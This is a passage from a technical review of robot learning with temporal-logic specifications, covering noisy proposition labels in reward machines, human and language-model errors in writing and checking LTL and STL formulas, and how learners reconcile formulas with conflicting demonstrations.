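- **Naive** tracking treats the detector's best guess as true.
- **Independent belief updating (IBU)** uses the probability of each label, but treats every reading as new evidence.
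- **Temporal dependency modelling (TDM)** trains a model to estimate the automaton state from the whole history, so it can account for repeated errors.

In their mining example, a robot has to deliver gold but can't reliably distinguish it from pyrite. Suppose the robot gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. Under IBU, its belief that it has gold after digging there k times is 1 − 0.7^k, which reaches 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct probability is still 30%, because digging again doesn't change what is in the cell.

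The policies showed the effects of these errors:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and delivers it | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen chores | Enters and does the chores | Wanders about outside | Enters and does the chores |
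| Touching a pillar of a named colour | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

When the agent reversed through the junction, the light was out of its camera's view. Red was usually less than 50% likely, so Naive tracking recorded no violation. In the kitchen task, each chore had a one-in-three chance of needing no work. IBU counted every step outside the kitchen as another chance that the chore was done, so its belief approached certainty while the agent was still in the foyer. All the agents received true rewards during training, so a misleading memory was enough to cause these failures.

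Li and colleagues also prove that Naive tracking and IBU can give the wrong belief in partially observed environments, however good the detector's estimates are. For example, in fog, the delivery robot might assign a 50% probability to having reached the goal. If the fog lifts and the robot turns out never to have been there, the probability should fall to zero. IBU can't lower it, because no transition leads out of Arrived.

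TDM performed about as well as an agent with true labels in all four environments. In each environment except the mining example, it learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the true automaton state, and a different formula would need new labels. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, labelled the traffic-light images nearly as well as a model trained on them, but the researchers tested GPT-4o's labels only with Naive tracking and IBU.

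#### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues also learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples several plausible label sequences from each episode and looks for a simple machine that fits most of them, so it can ignore some sensor errors. On most tasks it performed about as well as a hand-written machine, while a method that treated every label as correct did much worse under noise.

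With the noisiest sensors, Prob-IRM did well on tasks with up to three locations to visit in order and began to struggle with four, and its performance dropped sharply with five. A positive report from these sensors was right 80% of the time. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, the sensor is therefore wrong in only about 0.5% of steps, so the tests were milder than one might assume from the 80% figure.

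When every relevant sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct hand-written one. Small probabilities of having collected the coffee and reached the office accumulated in the hand-written machine's accepting state and ended episodes too early. The learned machine accumulated them more slowly. Prob-IRM still assumes that sensor errors are independent and that a reliable source, such as a human supervisor, reports when the task has ended and whether it succeeded.

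### Learning the labels from task feedback

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) starts with a known automaton but no detector. A neural network takes each environment state and outputs a probability for each symbol, such as "door" or "lava". The automaton turns these into probabilities for its next state and for the reward. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards match the real ones.

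The method earned almost as much reward as a reward machine with true labels, and generally much more than a recurrent network. But it needed frequent feedback, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which symbols appeared earlier. The researchers therefore gave rewards that increased as the automaton approached acceptance.

A network can predict every reward correctly and still get the labels wrong. For example, if the agent must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, swapping "door" and "pickaxe" doesn't change the predicted rewards. There are 6 ways to rearrange the three required symbols, and 4 ways to assign the two irrelevant ones without affecting the task, so 24 assignments fit equally well. Umili and colleagues call the wrong ones reasoning shortcuts. On average, about 27 of the 3,125 possible assignments fit their simpler tasks, and about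 6 fit the tasks that also had things to avoid.

A shortcut does no harm in the task where the robot learned it. But if the owner then writes a new formula that requires the door before the pickaxe, the robot will reverse the order.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the automaton and the labels together. Their method generally outperformed recurrent networks, especially when the task included things to avoid, but they gave it the correct number of symbols in advance. The learned automaton may help explain the agent's behaviour, but its symbols have no agreed meaning. An owner who wants to forbid gravel would first have to work out which symbol, if any, stands for it.

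### Vision-language models as labellers

A general-purpose VLM can label images without being trained for the task. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used Gemma-4-31B for this. In a simple grid of coloured shapes, 99.6% of its labels were correct. In a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, the figure was 85.7%, with large differences between propositions:

| Proposition | VLM accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
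|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 51.8% |
| Window unlocked | 97.0% | 54.5% |
| Drawer open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Cube in drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |

For the window, the VLM did worse than a labeller that always answers "not fully open". Training a small network on the VLM's labels removed the scattered errors in the grid, where accuracy rose to 100.0% after rounding. Accuracy on the open window was still only 58.3%, because a network trained on systematic errors learns to repeat them.

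RM-VLM tracks a belief that takes account of each label's error rates and of what is physically possible. A drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, for instance, so a report of an open drawer counts for little while the drawer is probably locked. These are the success rates in the robot scene:

| Task | Naive tracking | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
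| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The belief made up for poor labels in the first task, partly because the labels for the locks were good. It couldn't make up for them in the task where the robot had to recognise that the drawer and window were closed. But a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same VLM-based reward, so label accuracy alone doesn't determine the result. The Naive version also used a simpler reward machine, without the states for unlocking, so the gains come from both the belief and the more detailed machine.

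In a separate test, small labeling errors added up quickly. The researchers randomly flipped 2% of the labels in a grid task with six objects and rules about their order. With Naive tracking, the automaton state was wrong at some point in 46% of episodes, and success fell from 0.98 to 0.55. Under the same errors, success was 0.79 with RM-VLM's belief and zero with IBU. RM-VLM's belief requires error rates measured on trajectories with true labels. When the real rate was 5% but the method was set to 10%, it failed completely.

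### What remains of the guarantee?

A guarantee can survive a few label errors. For a formula φ:

Pr(the robot satisfies φ) ≥ Pr(it would with perfect labels) − Pr(any label is wrong during the run)

The last term is at most the expected number of wrong labels, whether or not the errors are independent. With two propositions, 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, that number is 0.02, so a computed probability of 0.95 guarantees only 0.93. With an error rate of 0.4%, the expected number is 0.8 and the guarantee falls to 0.15. With an error rate of 1%, it is 2 and there is no guarantee. These are worst-case figures, which a guarantee has to use even though many label errors don't affect the outcome.

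A POMDP like Djeumou's could in principle include the detector's errors in its observation probabilities. The planner could then choose a cautious route or observe again, and the computed probability of satisfying the specification would account for detection errors. That probability would still be wrong if the modelled error rates were wrong.

Measuring those rates is difficult. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector errs less than once in 10,000 frames requires checking about 30,000 independent frames and finding no errors. The real number would be higher because successive video frames are not independent. The frames also have to come from the places the trained policy visits, since a detector's error rate can depend on what it is checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. A detector that passes its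 test on the demonstrations therefore needs another test after training and on each new map.

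## How reliably do people write and check specifications?

A robot with perfect detectors will still do the wrong thing if its formula is wrong. Somebody has to write the formula or, if an algorithm infers it, check whether it guarantees what the owner wants. In experiments, people made many mistakes on both tasks.

### Writing a formula

Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* once attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience seemed to notice. To find out how common such mistakes are, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) first had 90 students on a logic course write LTL questions for one another. They then turned the most revealing questions into tests for three other groups:

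| Group | Wrong when writing LTL from English | Wrong when explaining LTL in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had encountered LTL before, and most of them worked in formal methods. Each answered only two writing questions, so their 28% figure is based on 58 answers. The questions were short and were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

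The most common mistake in writing specifications was leaving out "always". Suppose the delivery robot must keep off gravel whenever it rains. The formula rain ⇒ ¬gravel restricts only the first moment of the trip. The owner needs G (rain ⇒ ¬gravel), where G means "always".

Another question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. Several people wrote:

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

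This is incorrect because "eventually" can refer to any moment when the light is on, including the last, so the light may flash twenty times before it goes off for good. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students mistakenly assumed that "eventually" meant the first moment when the light is on, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

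People also misunderstood "until". Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of believing that p U q can hold even if q never happens. Someone with this belief would think that a robot parked on the road forever satisfies ¬gravel U goal. Another common answer was (G red) U ¬red, which the paper calls unsatisfiable. Under the standard definition, it holds if the light is off at the start, so even specialists can make mistakes with short formulas.

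Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. Some students took "will turn on" to mean that the blue light had to be off first. Without the 18 answers of this kind, the 2021 students' error rate would fall from 47% to about 41%. The participants also had no software to test their formulas, which an engineer would normally have.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also tested people on a version of LTL for finite sequences, which suits recorded demonstrations. One trap in this version is that G (kitchen ⇒ X room) is false for any recording that ends in the kitchen, because X ("next") requires another position to exist. At a symposium on this logic, 34% of the formulas that attendees wrote were wrong. The rates were 21% and 25% in two groups of students who had just had lectures and homework on the subject.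 Students on an embedded systems course, who were new to temporal logic and answered questions about ordinary LTL, got 63% to 66% wrong. The groups answered different sets of questions, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

The same research group built a free teaching tool, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). The tool creates wrong options for multiple-choice questions by applying known misconceptions to the correct formula, for instance by deleting an "always". After a mistake, it shows the learner a sequence that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. About 254 people had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025, and 23% of the answers were wrong. The 23% pools everyone's answers, so it doesn't show whether people improved with practice.

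### Formulas that allow too much

People often notice that a formula is too strict because the robot won't do something reasonable, but they may not notice that a formula is too permissive until the robot does something its owner thought was forbidden.

Alloy is a language for modelling software designs, and people can practise it on a website that compares each attempt with a hidden correct answer. Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, analysed 97,755 submissions from this site, mostly by novices. Relational formulas, which describe how objects are related at a single moment, were correct 37.05% of the time, compared with 24.13% for temporal formulas. About 7% of relational submissions and about 15% of temporal ones were wrong only because they allowed some bad behaviour. These shares rise to 24% and 45% if we include submissions that also forbade some good behaviour.

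In one exercise, users had to state that a protected file is never sent to the trash. A typical wrong answer omitted "always", so it required only that no protected file be in the trash in the first state.

These percentages are shares of submissions, not of people. Users can resubmit until they succeed, so one person may account for several wrong submissions, and the totals include submissions with syntax errors. The study also sorts submissions by the operators the user wrote. The answer about the trash contains no temporal operator, so it would count as relational, and the temporal figures probably miss many formulas that lack "always".

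Formulas with time limits cause similar problems. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed v goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One user with a background in formal logic wrote:

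F[0,30] ((v > 100) ⇒ G[0,20] (v > 100))

Every possible drive satisfies this formula:

- If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition "v > 100" is false at that moment. An if–then statement with a false condition is true, so the formula holds.
- If the speed stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it stays above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start. The if–then statement is therefore true at the start, and the formula holds again.

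Replacing ⇒ with ∧ fixes the mistake. The original formula would also mislead a learner that maximises robustness, because a parked car scores 100 and a car driving steadily at 130 scores 30.

### Checking what a formula guarantees

Checking a formula is mostly a search for behaviour that satisfies it but defeats its purpose. Suppose the owner never wants the delivery robot on gravel, and someone proposes ¬gravel U goal. The owner could imagine a hundred deliveries that satisfy the formula and stay on the road without finding out whether it is good enough. One delivery in which the robot reaches the goal and then parks on gravel is enough to reject it.

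Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this skill with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stood still. Each of 62 participants saw 30 combinations of a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers:

- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins
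- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- it is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50%.

People did lean towards "valid". They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. When they reanalysed Greenman's data on whether a particular sequence satisfies a formula, they found that people there also had more trouble recognising violations. Missing a violation is the more dangerous error, because people then approve specifications that permit failure.

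The participants' confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English or arranging the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English.

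Researchers often say that temporal logic makes a robot's behaviour interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three cited relevant research on people, and none tested whether anyone except the authors could interpret the formulas. The papers came from one search of one database, but the result suggests that researchers had mostly assumed people could read the formulas.

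#### Constructing examples

One remedy is to make people work through examples before they answer. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 participants and a new game, in which a blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without going near red players. Participants judged whether each of ten specifications was valid.

A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing trajectories. Two other groups had to draw three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that satisfied it before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each trajectory against the specification.

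| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but with only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of trajectories with feedback runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

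Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories that people drew didn't satisfy the specification. But even people who understood the constraints could reach the wrong conclusion. For invalid specifications, participants drew satisfying trajectories more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly had found winning examples, as the task required, and then concluded that every example would win. One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

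#### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The two studies' scores differ by 20 points but aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 33% in the first study, which had three options, and 50% in the second, which had two. The first group got 18% of the way from the guessing score to a perfect score, and the second got 30%. The studies also used different games, and the later formulas were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average. The bias towards "valid" may depend on the setting, since the later study found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications.

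Neither result shows how well an engineer would check the specification of a familiar robot. The participants were mostly members of the public who learned the notation and the game in one session, and few were experts. A wrong answer cost them a small bonus, whereas an engineer's mistake could cause an accident. In earlier experiments with Z, another specification language, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, so practice probably helps.

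However, the games were simpler than most real tasks in that "Blue wins" has an exact definition, so a computer could have answered every question. Hurley and colleagues used it to stand in for intentions that are hard to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People are most needed to check requirements like that, where there is no formal definition to compare the formula with.

### Templates and tools

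Engineers can reply that they rarely write formulas from scratch, because they can choose from catalogues of common patterns, such as "a response follows every request". Menghi and colleagues compiled a catalogue for robot missions from hundreds of requirements written in ordinary language. Greenman and colleagues note that this catalogue's pattern for visiting places in strict order would suit people who expect "eventually" to mean the first occurrence.

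Templates can prevent mistakes with symbols, but a user can still choose the wrong template. The best available evidence comes from Dokhanchi and colleagues, who studied a graphical tool called ViSpec that builds timed formulas from templates. Twenty people from a university and ten from industry used it to formalise requirements for a car. The researchers then ran automatic checks on 87 of the resulting specifications:

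| Result | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Always true or impossible to satisfy | 5 |
| Contained a redundant requirement | 9 |
| Contained a part that had no effect | 5 |
| Passed all checks | 68 |

Templates therefore don't eliminate logical errors, but automatic checks can catch some of those that remain. They would catch the formula that every drive satisfies, but not a sensible formula that expresses the wrong intention, such as a speed limit of 100 where the requirement is 160. Most checks were quick enough to be practical, although one took 11 hours. The figures don't show whether templates reduce errors, because the people who formalised the speed requirement without the tool were in a separate survey with only preliminary results, and they already knew temporal logic.

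Software can also test a formula against a model of the robot and show the user any violations. This helps when the robot is wrong and the formula is right, but if the same misunderstanding affects both, the software may find no violation. Even a clear example of unwanted behaviour may not be enough for people to fix the formula. An earlier study cited by Jovanovic and Sullivan found that both novices and experts struggled to repair an Alloy formula after seeing a scenario it should have forbidden.

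Changing the specification language can prevent some mistakes. Greenman's students used one version of LTL in which "after" meant "next". Some students wrote "after" between two conditions, as in ordinary English, and the software accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning than they intended. The course later replaced "after" with "next_state", which seemed to help, and Alloy's developers agreed to change the rule that had allowed such formulas.

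### Translation by language models

A robot's owner can now describe a task in ordinary language and have a language model write the formula. Results vary widely with the model and the kind of text. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It identified 98.5% of the relevant propositions but often missed timing that the text left implicit.

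Later models do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected five translations of each requirement from each model. The share of correct translations ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Depending on the model, at least one of the five translations was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but that helps only if somebody can tell which one is correct. Models released since then probably make fewer mistakes.

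The hardest requirements were short. One allowed manual override except under two conditions, e and h, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer was:

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) ⇒ X p)

Here a means that automatic mode selection is active, and p means that manual override is permitted. The formula requires override to be available when neither e nor h holds. If either holds, the if–then statement is automatically true, so the formula allows override in the cases where the requirement forbids it. The users who omitted "always" and the one who formalised the speed requirement also wrote formulas that looked right but allowed too much.

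Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many translations covered only the speaker or only the listeners, and 27% were correct. Across all the requirements, leaving out part of the text was the most common error.

A formula's correct grammar is little evidence that its meaning is correct. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas a specialised system produced were well formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. That was still better than the 2024 general-purpose models it was compared with.

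Short instructions to robots are easier to translate into formulas. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that lets the user set a target success rate and asks for help when it is unsure. In tests, it never asked for help with a target of 95%, and it asked in 4% of cases with a target of 99%. The guarantee of this success rate assumes that new instructions resemble the 200 examples used to calibrate the system. One of the system's models mistranslated "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there" by putting "always" in the wrong place in the formula, which required the robot to be at the monument from the start.

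#### Do people catch the errors?

No published experiment appears to measure how often people notice mistakes in formulas written by language models. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the translations themselves. They recommend giving non-experts a written explanation from the model and a timeline diagram of the formula, but they didn't test either on users. An explanation could also hide a mistake if the model restates the requirement instead of describing what the incorrect override formula means. The robot system LIMP, part of Quartey's dissertation, also shows users its interpretation of an instruction so they can inspect it.

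The closest evidence comes from the capture-the-flag experiment, where plain English didn't make people significantly more accurate. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could instead find edge cases to show people, such as trajectories that only just satisfy an STL formula. For ¬gravel U goal, a useful edge case would be a delivery that ends with the robot parked on gravel, which the owner could reject without knowing any LTL.

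## What happens when the specification is wrong or contradicts the demonstrations?

A wrong formula can be too weak, too strong, or both. A learner can often recover from a formula that is too weak with more demonstrations. Whether it can recover from one that is too strong depends on how it uses the formula.

### Too weak and too strong

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has reward A, with its gravel penalty, but writes only F goal. This formula is too weak to rule out rewards B and C, because the best routes under both satisfy it on the new map. The robot may therefore drive over the gravel. A few demonstrations on the new map could still show that A is the right reward.

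Now suppose the owner's true reward is B and they don't mind gravel, but a cautious colleague writes ¬gravel U goal, which is too strong. A learner that discards every reward whose best policy breaks the formula will discard B and keep A. Even a hundred demonstrations of the owner driving across gravel won't bring B back, because the learner no longer considers it.

The same formula can also be too weak, since it lets the robot park on gravel after the delivery, and fixing one error doesn't fix the other.

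### The formula as evidence

A learner can treat the formula as evidence about the reward instead of as a filter. Suppose A and B start at equal odds, and the author would write the gravel rule with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. The odds of A become:

1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4, so A has a probability of 0.8

Then somebody demonstrates a trip that crosses gravel. Such a trip has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.6 under B:

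4 × (0.05 / 0.6) = 1/3, so A has a probability of 0.25

The table adds a second trip of the same kind and compares the result with two other learners:

| Evidence so far | No formula | Formula as evidence | Formula as a hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The gravel rule | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| One trip across gravel | 7.7% | 25% | 100% |
| Two trips across gravel | 0.7% | 2.7% | 100% |

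The hard filter assumes that nobody with reward B would ever write the rule, so it changes that probability from 0.2 to 0. This is hard to defend when researchers in Greenman's study got 28% of their short formulas wrong. A learner using the filter can still report a conflict if it monitors how probable the demonstrations are under reward A. Two trips across gravel have a probability of only 0.0025, but the learner can't tell from this how to resolve the conflict.

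The calculation also assumes that the formula and the demonstrations are independent evidence. If one person supplied both and misunderstood the task, the formula and the demonstrations may agree and both be wrong.

#### When both sources are confident

Bayes' rule gives unreliable answers when the formula and the demonstrations strongly contradict each other. Suppose the formula makes hypothesis A a million times more likely than hypothesis B, while the demonstrations make B ten thousand times more likely than A. Combining the two favours A by 100 to 1. If the formula instead favoured A by ten thousand and the demonstrations favoured B by a million, the result would favour B by 100 to 1. Nobody can estimate ratios this extreme accurately, so either result is mostly a guess, even though it looks confident.

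*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies this problem for two conflicting reward functions. In its example, Alice asks for avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. At least one of the two methods used to infer her preferences is confidently wrong, so the paper proposes falling back on a broader distribution that also includes reward functions between the two inferred ones.

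They give the example of an assistant booking a flight. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Each is the best choice under some trade-off between her stated preference and her past behaviour, so the assistant should ask her before it books.

A broad distribution over rewards is also more likely to include the true one, which matters most in a new environment. But it makes the robot more cautious, because a robot that considers many rewards plausible has less reason to act. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this trade-off in all the methods they compared. Their experiments used a toy environment and no temporal formulas.

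### Can demonstrations overrule the formula?

Methods that combine formulas and demonstrations differ in how much a contrary demonstration can change:

| Use of the formula | Effect of repeated trips across gravel | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | None on the rule | A formula that is too strong stays in force |
| Minimum probability | None on the minimum | The minimum allows for accidents but not for a wrong rule |
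| Weighted bonus or penalty | They can outweigh the formula | Careless demonstrations can outweigh a correct formula |
| Belief over formulas | They shift belief towards looser formulas | The right formula may not be among the candidates |

If the rule against crossing gravel has a minimum probability of 0.9, the robot can cross gravel on at most 10% of trips, even if the expert has good reasons to do so on 60%. Djeumou's algorithm is slightly more flexible because it penalises policies that miss the minimum instead of rejecting them.

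Wen's bonus behaves more like the Bayesian calculation. Minimising Wen's objective is the same as maximising the probability of the demonstrations multiplied by exp(μ Σ y), so the bonus acts as a prior over rewards. The experiment had at most 100 starting cells and μ was 0.01, so the prior favoured a reward whose policy always satisfied the formula over one whose policy never did by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A single demonstration that is 12 times more probable under the second reward would outweigh the prior.

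Adding a specified reward to an inferred one with a fixed weight has a similar effect. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) does this and calls it a simple way to trade off the two, but notes that the conflict remains. The weight determines which source takes priority but gives no reason to think that source is right.

Shah and colleagues use a probability distribution over formulas, so their method can correct a wrong first guess, but only if the templates include the right formula.

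### Two readings of "until"

The Warthog experiment contains both a disputed formula and a conflict with the expert. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* requires the vehicle to satisfy ¬gravel U goal with a probability of at least 0.9. The paper says this only means that the vehicle should not drive on gravel if it reaches a target, and doesn't necessarily force it to reach one.

The formula does require the vehicle to reach the goal, because the paper defines "eventually p" as "true until p". If "until" could hold without its second part ever coming true, "true until p" would hold for every sequence and "eventually" would mean nothing. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) states the same requirement for finite recordings, where p U q holds only if q is true at some position and p is true at every position before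 it.

Suppose the vehicle stays on the road for the whole run and never arrives. The formula is false under the paper's definition and true under the weak "until" that some authors use. A second run separates the weak "until" from the paper's remark:

| Run | "Until" as defined | Weak "until" | "If it arrives, no gravel on the way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the road, never arrives | False | True | True |
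| Crosses gravel, never arrives | False | False | True |
| Stays on the road and arrives | True | True | True |

The remark therefore describes something even looser than the weak "until", because it says nothing about gravel on trips that never reach the goal.

The difference can determine whether a policy is acceptable. If a policy reaches the goal by road in half of its runs and idles on the road in the others, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 under the paper's definition and 1 under the weak "until". In the Warthog experiment, the reward also had a feature for reaching the goal, so the vehicle was rewarded for arriving under either definition. Without that feature, a robot might have no incentive to arrive under the weak "until".

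### When should the formula override the expert?

According to the paper, the vehicle often crosses gravel in the Warthog demonstrations, so the formula overrides the expert. The researchers could call these demonstrations suboptimal because they had defined a true reward for comparison. This reward is −30 for a gravel cell, 0.2 for a road cell and −0.5 for every step. It makes a detour of about 100 road cells worth taking to avoid one gravel cell, but the expert did not drive that way.

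An owner with only the recordings couldn't tell whether the driver was careless or didn't mind gravel. The experiment shows that a formula can help when it is right and the demonstrations are wrong, but it can't show what happens when the formula is wrong and the demonstrations are right.

Overriding the expert makes sense if whoever wrote the formula knows something that the demonstrator didn't know or couldn't act on. The PR2's demonstrator tipped the cup early because it was hard to hold steady from a distance, and nobody wanted the robot to copy that. Similarly, gravel might damage the wheels too slowly for a driver to notice on any one trip. But if several drivers leave a clear road at the same place to cross the same gravel, they probably have a reason, and the formula's author should find out what it is.

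The robot can also ask for another demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the observation that people attend unevenly to features when nobody guides them. The robot directs the demonstrator's attention to features that the first demonstrations left unclear, then collects new demonstrations. It assumes that both sets reflect the same reward, but models the demonstrator's level of care for each feature separately in each set.

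In the Bayesian example, suppose an inattentive driver with reward A would cross gravel 40% of the time instead of 5%. The first crossing then lowers the probability of A only from 80% to 73%. If the driver avoids gravel after a reminder, the probability rises to 86%. If the driver crosses it again despite the reminder, the probability falls to 18%, and the formula needs to be rechecked.

#### Correcting the demonstration or doubting the recording

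Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, always treat the specification as correct. Their method leaves demonstrations that satisfy it unchanged. When a demonstration violates the specification, an optimiser looks for a trajectory of the same length that satisfies it, obeys an approximate model of the robot's motion, and stays as close as possible to the original. The repaired trajectories then guide reinforcement learning by rewarding the robot for staying near them.

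They tested this in simulation, with 50 demonstrations per task. When two robots had to cover two goals while avoiding obstacles, the method and a hand-designed reward both succeeded every time, but the method had a 47% lower rate of obstacle costs. With one robot, the costs were similar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair, because the method's main reward came from the specification, not the hand-designed function. The repaired trajectories guide learning through potential shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy. The demonstrations also came from partly trained or deliberately incautious agents, so no demonstration broke the rules for a good reason.

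When inferring a formula, Fahim and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the recording may be wrong. The user sets a bound k on the number of misread propositions. Suppose the candidate formula is G ¬gravel and a recording reads road, gravel, goal. With k = 1, the gravel reading may be a sensor error, so the recording is compatible with the formula, but a recording with two gravel readings is not. In their tests, this approach recovered formulas closer to the true ones than an existing method did. With a large k, however, the method can dismiss every real trip across gravel as sensor error.

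### Automatic checks

#### Testing the demonstrations

The simplest check replays each demonstration through the task automaton and reports the step, if any, at which the automaton enters Failed. This can reveal a formula that is too strong but not one that is too weak, because every demonstration satisfies the formula "true".

Demonstrations can also satisfy a rule without testing it. Suppose the rule is G (rain ⇒ ¬gravel) and the owner recorded every demonstration on a dry day. They all satisfy the rule, but only because it never rained. Verification researchers use the term vacuity when a formula holds for a trivial reason like this. Dokhanchi and colleagues detect it by checking whether a recording also satisfies "the condition never happens", which here is G ¬rain. If it does, the owner shouldn't count that recording as support for the rule.

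#### Satisfiability, redundancy and inherent vacuity

Other checks need only the formula. A solver first looks for a sequence that satisfies it. If it finds none, the task is impossible. The solver then looks for a sequence that violates the formula, and if there is none, the formula requires nothing.

The solver can also test whether one formula implies another by looking for a sequence that satisfies the first and violates the second. To find redundant requirements, it removes each one in turn and tests whether the rest imply it. In Wen's formula (¬gravel U goal) ∧ F goal, it would flag F goal as redundant if U is the strong "until", but not if U is the weak "until". An author could use such a warning to tell which "until" the software uses.

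To find parts that have no effect, the solver replaces one occurrence of a proposition with "false" and tests whether the original formula implies the new one. Dokhanchi and colleagues give this example:

F[0,10] (speed > 100 ∨ F[0,10] (speed > 80))

Replacing "speed > 100" with "false" makes no difference, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A solver that treats the two inequalities as unrelated propositions would not detect this, so the tool first divides the speeds into non-overlapping bands.

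#### Realizability

A formula can be satisfiable and still be impossible to guarantee. It is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, within any stated assumptions. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use the example of a lift in a building with three floors. Among its requirements are:

- start on the first floor
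- don't move up unless someone has pressed a button
- keep returning to the second floor forever.

If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't leave the first floor. These three requirements form an unrealizable core, a set that no controller can guarantee but that becomes realizable if the engineer removes any one of them. The full specification has six cores, and all of them contain the rule about moving up, so it is the only requirement that the engineer could remove or weaken on its own to fix the problem.

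For a delivery robot in an MDP, the corresponding check computes the highest probability of satisfying the formula on the map. If a van blocks the only road 30% of the time and the robot can't wait, no policy can do better than 0.7, so a required minimum of 0.9 is impossible.

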